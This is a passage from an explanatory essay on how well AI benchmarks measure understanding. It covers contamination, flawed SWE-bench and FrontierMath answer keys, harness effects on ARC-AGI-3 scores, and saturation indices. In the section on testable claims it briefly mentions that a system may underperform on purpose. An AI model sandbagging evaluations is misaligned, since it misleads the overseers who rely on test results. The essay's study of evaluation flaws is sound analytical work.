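Wang and Heckel (2026) partly answer this in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They gave each model one example with its answer, and then the benchmark's questions without answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each question, so training had to build mostly on what the model could already do. Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in mathematics led the original model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead almost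 vanished. (The earlier scores came from separate papers, so differences in testing may have inflated the 27 points.) One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs and kept its advantage, so extra training can add more than familiarity with the task.

Equal practice also changes which models look best. In the 2024 study, a model's rank on GSM8K moved by 7.7 places on average, and in one case by 21. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, repeated the procedure with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agreed. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, the average share of pairs ranked in the same order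 rose from 76 to 88 per cent. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The new ranking compares models' potential, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's term for how well they perform once adapted to a task. They still recommend testing models as they are to measure how well they perform when deployed. Closer agreement between benchmarks makes them more useful for distinguishing models, but it doesn't show why any model succeeds. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Outside evaluators also can't retrain closed models.

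Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. Hardt, one of those colleagues, has since written a book about benchmarks. An October 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains the phrase: statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet, and the field made progress anyway.

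### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug reported in open-source software. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In six months the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

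To check for exposure, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini recited one problem and its repair when given only the task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but the audit doesn't estimate how many points that exposure added to their scores.

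OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify.

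With these flaws, a pass becomes evidence of memory rather than skill. Suppose a good programmer who has never seen the repair has a 2 per cent chance of guessing the required name, and a model that has read the repair has a 50 per cent chance of using that name. A pass then favours memory over skill by 25 to 1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't clearly ask for, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A human expert on that software might have known this too, so the knowledge was legitimate, but the benchmark was supposed to measure something else.

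The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If they were impossible without inside knowledge, an unexposed model could score at most 83.6 per cent. Exposure raises scores and bad tests lower them, so a score of 80.9 per cent could be too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

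If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70 per cent, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. Leaked repairs could explain this, but so could tests that were too lenient. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was a test that let incomplete repairs pass. Reducing exposure had not been enough to make the scores trustworthy.

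### What survives

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests asking which property of a benchmark survives: the ordering of the models, the level of the scores or the construct (the ability the test claims to measure). In the GSM1k study, some models' benchmark scores were too high, and because the models didn't all drop by the same amount, the ordering was not entirely reliable either. But even the models with the largest drops could solve new school problems, so that part of the construct survived. Someone who needed a program to solve such problems could still use them.

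Passing on a leaked item is the weakest evidence, because recalling one answer may not help a system with any other question. Training on a near copy of an item, or practising the task, can produce an ability that carries over to similar work. However the model acquired that ability, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would count it as understanding if it produced good enough answers across the whole scope. Queloz and Beckmann would still ask whether practice had produced more than a set of routines.

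For many users the narrower finding is enough. A programmer who maintains one of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified may find it useful that a model remembers the project's release notes. A company with private code can't count on the same help, so it would have to test the model on repairs from its own records.

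## When does a failed test show that understanding is missing?

A failure is good evidence against understanding only if a system that understands would probably have passed. Suppose the company runs the code-repair test and the model repairs almost nothing. The model may be unable to fix the code, or it may have fixed the code but returned it in a form the marking program couldn't read.

The likelihood ratio for a failure is

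*P*(fail | understands) / *P*(fail | does not understand).

In the original contract-law test, this ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so a failure lowers the evaluator's probability that the model understands from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The model that often replies with an essay instead of a letter would pass only half the time even if it understood contract law. Its ratio is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so a failure lowers her probability only to 12 per cent. A pass on the same test would still have a ratio of 10, so a test can be much more informative when a model passes than when it fails.

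Replying with a letter is an auxiliary demand here, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Developmental psychologists have argued about such demands for decades, because a young child may fail a task by misunderstanding the question or forgetting part of it.

### Asking for a judgement and reading the probabilities

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the extra demands of a task can hide what a language model is able to do. One of their tasks used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A tester can show a model both sentences and ask it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one. The model then has to interpret the question and connect its answer to a number. The tester can instead give the model each sentence separately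 and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The model then has no question to interpret, and assigning probabilities to text is what developers train it to do.

The study covered 13 models with public weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters. Reading the probabilities generally gave better results than asking the models questions. When asked, the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance, so an evaluator who only asked would have concluded that they couldn't recognise a grammatical sentence.

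The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller for larger models. Hu and Frank found the same trend for predicting the last word of a passage and for completing patterns of digits, where they compared writing the answer with choosing it from a list. The trend was not significant for trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. (The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

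A test can make fewer auxiliary demands without being easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but still test only arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories also tests reading. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical is less clearly separate from understanding grammar than reading is from arithmetic. Someone who wants to know whether a model writes grammatically can ignore its failure to answer questions about grammatical rules. Queloz and Beckmann, who treat stating the principle as one sign of understanding, would have more reason to count that failure as a sign that understanding is missing.

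Researchers also use probabilities to test base models, which developers haven't yet trained to answer questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses a false-belief story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. A base model may not answer a question about the story in the required format, but a tester can still compare the probabilities it assigns to "blue" and "green" in a sentence about where Maxi will look.

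*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the OLMo 2 family of models through training. OLMo 2 had seen about an eighth of its training data before it beat chance on false-belief stories. Small models scored lower on these stories than on true-belief stories, in which the character knows where the object is, but larger models scored higher on the false-belief stories. A growing tendency to name the object's first location could produce that pattern without any grasp of beliefs.

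*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) added a useful control, a question about a second character who can't have a false belief. When the first character didn't know about the move, OLMo 2 13B still leaned towards the first location for the second character, as if one character's ignorance applied to both. This error is better evidence of missing understanding than a failure to answer in the right format, because the test didn't require a particular format.

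### Anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers doubt a model's successes more readily than they doubt its failures. They define anthropocentric bias as holding models to human standards without good reason, or dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours.

One form of this bias is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe three other possible causes:

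- **Auxiliary task demands.** Language models had matched people on puzzles that ask how a string of letters should change, given an example. When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models' scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which models do poorly unless they can run code.
- **Too little computation.** An experimental model had to decide whether a person making lamps needed larger jars because the "jars" or the "glow sticks" were too big. It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.
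- **Interference.** A small network learned a general method for modular addition (the kind used with clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2). It kept making mistakes on new sums until further training cleared away the answers it had memorised earlier.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's method can't be general if people would use a different one. A network might add numbers by a procedure no person would use and still get new sums right. Millière and Rathkopf would deny competence to a table of memorised sums, because it can't handle new ones. Their standard is generality, so it doesn't support counting Claude's rule for the middle colour as competence either, since the rule broke down when the same colours appeared in a different order.

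According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between models and people must respect the difference between competence and performance, which means testing both under equivalent conditions. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than models, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, as people may have from their practice.

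### Keeping the claim testable

If defenders of a system can blame every failure on an auxiliary demand, no test result can count against its competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", and this definition can be misused in the same way, because defenders can revise the ideal conditions after each failure.

The claim that a model failed because of a task demand stays testable if its defender names the demand and predicts how the model will do without it. If the contract-law model is said to have failed because it wrote essays, a lawyer can mark the essays. If they are also wrong, that explanation fails, and a new one would need its own test.

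A tester can also measure the demand separately. If Webb and colleagues' explanation is right, models will struggle to say which letter is fifth in the rearranged alphabet, and their analogies will improve once they can run code to count. A model that counted perfectly and still got the analogies wrong would be evidence against the explanation. The case for excusing some failures on ConceptARC's images is strong because the researchers could see that the models had got the size of the grid wrong.

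Removing an unrelated demand from a test should help only systems that have the ability being tested. A prompt with worked examples may remove such a demand or give away the method. This ambiguity also made the gains from answered examples in Saxena and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests difficult to interpret. A negative control, a system that lacks the ability, can help to tell which happened. If the control improves as much as the other systems, the new version of the test is probably just easier.

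Hu and Frank's study meets part of this standard because they predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more. The prediction would have failed if weak models had done equally badly under both methods.

A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case removing auxiliary demands won't necessarily raise its score.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers at Apple started the best-known dispute of this kind in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules:

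- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row swap sides;
- River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present;
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

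A program checked every move. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The first two could use up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On small puzzles, versions of the same models without the chain of thought did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, even though most were well short of their limit.

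Two further results seemed to rule out simple explanations. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt contained the solution method. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training, because the web contains few examples. They conclude that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise.

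The most damaging objection in Lawsen's (2025) reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, concerned River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study counted every answer to these versions as a failure. Such a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1, because nobody could have passed. The objection doesn't affect the 11-move puzzle, which has only three pairs and can be solved.

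Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output token limits. A solution with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, at about 10 tokens each. The table compares this with another possible explanation, that a model makes occasional slips at a constant rate. The last column assumes that the model solves the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no slips |
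|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

The token limit makes the puzzle impossible from 13 disks upwards, but most models collapsed before nine. An early version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have fitted well, but it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected the figure after commenters pointed this out. A constant rate of slips doesn't fit well either, because it would produce a gradual decline, with about two-thirds of the answers still right at eight disks. Nearly all the solutions in Claude's reasoning were wrong at that size.

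Lawsen's revised explanation is that models choose to stop early. In another person's rerun of the experiment, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain some failures and perhaps the drop in thinking. But Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude's first error with 12 disks came before move 50, although it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks. This seems more like a wrong move than a deliberate stop, unless the checking program treated the two alike.

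When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. It also doesn't contradict the Apple result, because models that were given the method still couldn't carry it out. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut of accepting a general procedure in place of many separate answers would therefore mislead a tester here.

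Researchers still disagree about whether carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake is part of understanding the puzzle. Many people who understand Tower of Hanoi would lose their place somewhere in 1,023 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues compared the models only with one another, not with people. Someone who wanted a model to carry out a long procedure at work would still care about the failure, whatever its cause. Showing the model a position from the middle of a large puzzle and asking only for the next move would be a fairer test of understanding, because the answer is short and the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

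The Apple experiment tested models from early 2025 or earlier, and Lawsen's small trial used newer models but changed the task. More recent evidence about long, unfamiliar puzzles comes from a set of games.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out the controls, rules and goal. At least two people without special training solved each game. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a player can finish a game and still score below 100 per cent.

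Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two of these models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. The analysis identified three main patterns of error.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not see how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its sixth step that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Sometimes a model finished a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click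 teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the analysis would support critics who say that language models match patterns without understanding. That was a reasonable reading of the replays, but they recorded a model working inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory.

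In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, a setting called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it identified a specific demand that the harness imposed and reported results with that demand removed.

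It also casts some doubt on the analysis of the 160 runs. On one game, GPT-5.5 identified the right idea, a mirror effect, and then drifted through Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model might do this because it can't commit to an idea or because it can't remember why it chose it. Still, memory probably wasn't the main problem. Tripling GPT-5.5's score would leave it at about 1.3 per cent, although the effect could be larger for some models than others. Newer models also did much better with the same harness.

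### Which score measures the model?

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, it kept its private reasoning and used compaction, and its best score was 99.9 per cent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
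|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model was the same in both columns, so the Standard score greatly understates how well it can learn these games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. Within the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which survive, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

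ARC Prize says the harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory its developer designed for it. TNW admits that its launch coverage confused the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. The fair comparison would have used Astra's score with the Standard harness, which was 62.7 per cent.

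The adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, and a test that erased their thoughts after every action would have been a poor measure of their ability to learn. An equal comparison should therefore let the model keep its reasoning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness where it could write and run code. The people had no such tools, so this comparison is not equal, and ARC Prize warns that the results describe the model and its tools together.

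The 99.9 per cent score measures the model together with the adapter, just as the Standard score measures the model together with the Standard harness, which decides what the model can see. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify the S in "Does S understand T?" therefore applies to both scores. A developer whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect a result closer to the Standard score.

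The Standard score still gives some information about competence. The best result on that harness rose from under 1 per cent in the spring to 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and then to 62.7 per cent for Astra. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed the Opus 5 result to better reasoning. The later models had some ability that the earlier ones lacked, even if part of it was only writing themselves better notes.

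## When does a test stop being informative?

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 at every setting, so the results were of little use for comparing those settings. Similarly, when nearly every candidate passes an exam, we can't use the marks to tell who is better, however good the questions are.

When all models score about the same on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. The scores alone don't show whether the test still distinguishes between explanations of their performance, such as understanding and memory.

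### How much one item reveals

Psychologists who design exams use item response theory, which describes how the chance of a right answer depends on ability:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *P* is the probability that a test-taker answers the item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The test-taker's ability is *θ* (theta), and the item's difficulty is *b*, measured on the same scale. When *θ* equals *b*, *P* is one half. The discrimination parameter *a* sets how steeply *P* rises with ability.

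The information an item provides about ability is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the test's total information, which is the sum of the information from each item. If *a* is 1.5, an item that a model passes half the time has an information of 0.56, and one that it passes 98 per cent of the time has 0.044. An evaluator would need nearly 1,300 of the easier items to estimate the model's ability as precisely as with 100 of the harder ones.

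Suppose one model's ability is 0.5 higher than another's. On items that the weaker model passes half the time, the stronger one passes 68 per cent of the time, and about 115 items give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. On items that the weaker model passes 98 per cent of the time, the stronger one passes 99 per cent, and the same chance of detection requires about 2,100 items.

The formula is symmetrical, so items that are too hard are also uninformative. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent. An item that a model solves 3 per cent of the time gives about a ninth as much information as one it solves half the time.

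A test can also be uninformative when some of its problems are too easy and the rest are too hard. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* that this revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved.

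How much a test item reveals depends on the model as well as the item, so a test can be useless for the leading models and still useful for weaker ones. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found that the leading developers they reviewed no longer reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 98.6 per cent on MATH-500. That score would put it among the best models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best ones now.

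### An index of saturation

Saturation is the state of a benchmark whose top systems score near its ceiling and can't be told apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, devised an index for it that runs from 0 to 1. It uses the number of items *n*, the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅:

1. Reduce the number of items to an effective size *m*, which is *n* raised to the power *α*. By default *α* is 0.5, so *m* is the square root of *n*.
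2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the scores, SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*).
3. Divide the gap by its standard error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.
4. Calculate the index, *S* = exp(−*R*²).

An index near 1 means the gap between the first and fifth models is small compared with the estimated noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

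If a benchmark has 1,000 items, a best score of 0.95 and a fifth-best score of 0.92, its effective size is 31.6 and the standard error is √(0.0475/31.6 + 0.0736/31.6), or about 0.062. The gap of 0.03 divided by this standard error is 0.48, which gives an index of about 0.79, or high saturation. With all 1,000 items in place of the effective size, the standard error is 0.011, the ratio is 2.73 and the index is about 0.0006, or very low saturation.

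The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, with the same two scores.

| Items | Index with the default effective size | Index with the raw size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | almost 0 |

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of each benchmark's size to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the raw sizes would give the largest ones tiny standard errors. Some discount is also reasonable because similar items don't provide independent evidence. But the data don't show that the discount should be a square root, which counts 1,000 items as about 32.

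The study's default standard error seems too cautious. At the usual 95 per cent level, two models would have to differ by 12 points on the 1,000-item benchmark before the difference counted as real. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, has an index of 0.22, and the study describes it as still discriminating strongly between models. Yet the 11.4-point gap between its first and fifth models is only 1.23 default standard errors, below the 1.96 needed to meet the study's 95 per cent criterion. If the standard error were based on the full 2,500 questions, the same gap would be nearly nine standard errors.

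The raw size has the opposite fault, because the index compares the best of five models with the worst. Even if all five were equally good, chance would usually spread their scores out, and on the 1,000-item benchmark it would produce a gap of 3 points or more about one time in twenty. A 3-point gap is therefore some evidence of a real difference, but it hardly justifies an index of 0.0006.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much these choices matter. The order of the benchmarks, from least to most saturated, was similar with the default and raw sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 per cent) stayed in the same category. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48.3 per cent in the same category. They point out that most of the benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one, and that the order is stable. The index is therefore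 better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

### What the study found

Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks (29) had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These figures are rough because they depend on the default effective size. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) conclude from them that a small difference in scores often doesn't reflect a meaningful difference in ability, but that this doesn't make the benchmark invalid.

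In a regression that combined many properties of the benchmarks, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the link between size and saturation comes from the formula, since adding items lowers the saturation index even when the scores stay the same. Writing larger tests is still good advice, because a larger test measures small differences more precisely. But the link doesn't show that larger benchmarks contain better questions or take longer for models to master.

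A benchmark's age had only a weak effect on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The study may understate the effect because it excluded benchmarks without up-to-date results, and researchers tend to stop running a benchmark once it is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests, but acknowledge that their analysis can't establish the cause.

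More surprisingly, keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference, and the study concludes that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark. That may be right, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect even a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, for instance, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent.

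The comparison of answer formats is more convincing, because it had 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with free answers, and the two groups were of similar ages. It found no meaningful difference between the formats. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

The study found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. One of its examples was ARC-AGI, where scores have since risen most of the way to the maximum.

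### Stuck below the ceiling

Top models can also have nearly equal scores well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. On LiveBench, which its makers regularly update with new questions, the top five models scored around 79 per cent, within about one point of each other, and the index is 0.99. That is higher than the 0.92 for MATH-500, where the top five scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent.

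The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a benchmark where progress has stagnated from one where models are close to the maximum possible score. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become informative again when a new kind of model gets past the point where the others are stuck, but a benchmark on which every model scores 99 per cent has almost nothing left to measure.

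When scores stop rising, the models may all share a weakness, or the remaining items may be impossible to pass because their stored answers are wrong. Even a perfect system would be marked wrong on such items, as happened with sound repairs in the SWE-bench audits.

### Wrong answers in the key

FrontierMath shows how far a faulty answer key can distort a score. Its several hundred original problems are divided into Tiers 1–3 and the harder Tier 4. Many of the answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very unlikely. Second reviewers checked a random sample of the problems for Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, and found that about one in 20 needed correcting.

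Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tried to estimate the largest share of the benchmark that the models of October 2025 could solve. The best single run had solved 29 per cent of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and at least one model had solved 57 per cent (165 of 290) at least once. Epoch guessed that further runs would never raise the combined total above 70 per cent. Allowing for errors in up to 10 per cent of the problems, it concluded that about 20 per cent were beyond the models' ability.

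In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that marked one Tier 4 problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem without getting credit. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 42 per cent of the problems.

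This changes what the October estimate means. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 needed correction or removal. If no model could have received credit for those, the ceiling was about 57 per cent, the same share that models had already solved at least once. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a model can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a faulty problem. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models were probably faulty.

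Individual models' scores rose after the correction. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, says that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35 per cent to 72.5 per cent, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. But some of it must have had another cause, such as different settings or luck. The earlier score is 17 of the 48 private problems. Even if the model had kept all 17 and solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 29 of the 41 in the new version, or 71 per cent.

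Digital Applied also reports that the models stayed in much the same order, so the faulty version still showed fairly well which ones were better at mathematics, even though it was a poor measure of how many hard problems they could solve. Mistakes in the test caused part of GPT-5.5's failure on two-thirds of Tier 4 in April, so the whole failure rate could not be attributed to a lack of understanding.

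One warning sign is several models giving the same "wrong" answer. On a multiple-choice test, they may all have been misled by the same option. But when the answer is a twelve-digit number, agreement usually means that the models are right or have misread the question in the same specific way. In January 2026, Epoch found that one of its public problems was worded incorrectly and that several models had correctly answered it as written.

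### Low scores by selection

New benchmarks often start with very low scores, sometimes mainly because of how their makers chose the questions rather than because of a general weakness in the models. Before Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025, its makers tried candidate questions on leading language models and discarded those the models could answer, so the models were bound to do badly on the rest.

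An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A model has a 95 per cent chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions and a 5 per cent chance for each of 500 hard ones, so it scores about 50 per cent overall. The test makers run it once and keep only the questions it gets wrong, which will be about 25 of the easy ones and 475 of the hard ones. On the finished test, the same model scores about 9.5 per cent, though its ability hasn't changed. That score is a fair measure of how it does on those 500 questions, but it doesn't show that the model knows less than a tenth of the subject.

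The same filter also distorts comparisons between models. A second model that is just as able as the first but has unrelated gaps in its knowledge would score about 50 per cent on the finished test, five times the first model's score, because nobody used it to choose the questions. Real models have many gaps in common, so the advantage would be smaller. Even so, the first big improvement on a filtered test may partly reflect the choice of models for the filter.

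A filter that keeps the questions a model fails also collects errors. If 50 of the 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers them correctly will be marked wrong, and the filter will keep all 50. It will remove about half of the sound questions, so the share of faulty ones will nearly double, from 5 per cent to about 10. A filter that removed more of the sound questions would raise it further. Good reviewers can catch some of these errors, but they will have the most difficulty with the questions that most need checking.

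Humanity's Last Exam can still help compare models. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain listed scores with tools of 64.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 46.0 for Inkling, another recent model, and 11.2 for Sarvam-105B. These gaps are far larger than measurement error, although differences in the tools and settings may account for part of them. Sarvam-105B's score was low despite its near-perfect score on MATH-500, so a near-perfect score on that test does not imply a high score on a harder one.

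### The ARC puzzles, 2024 to 2026

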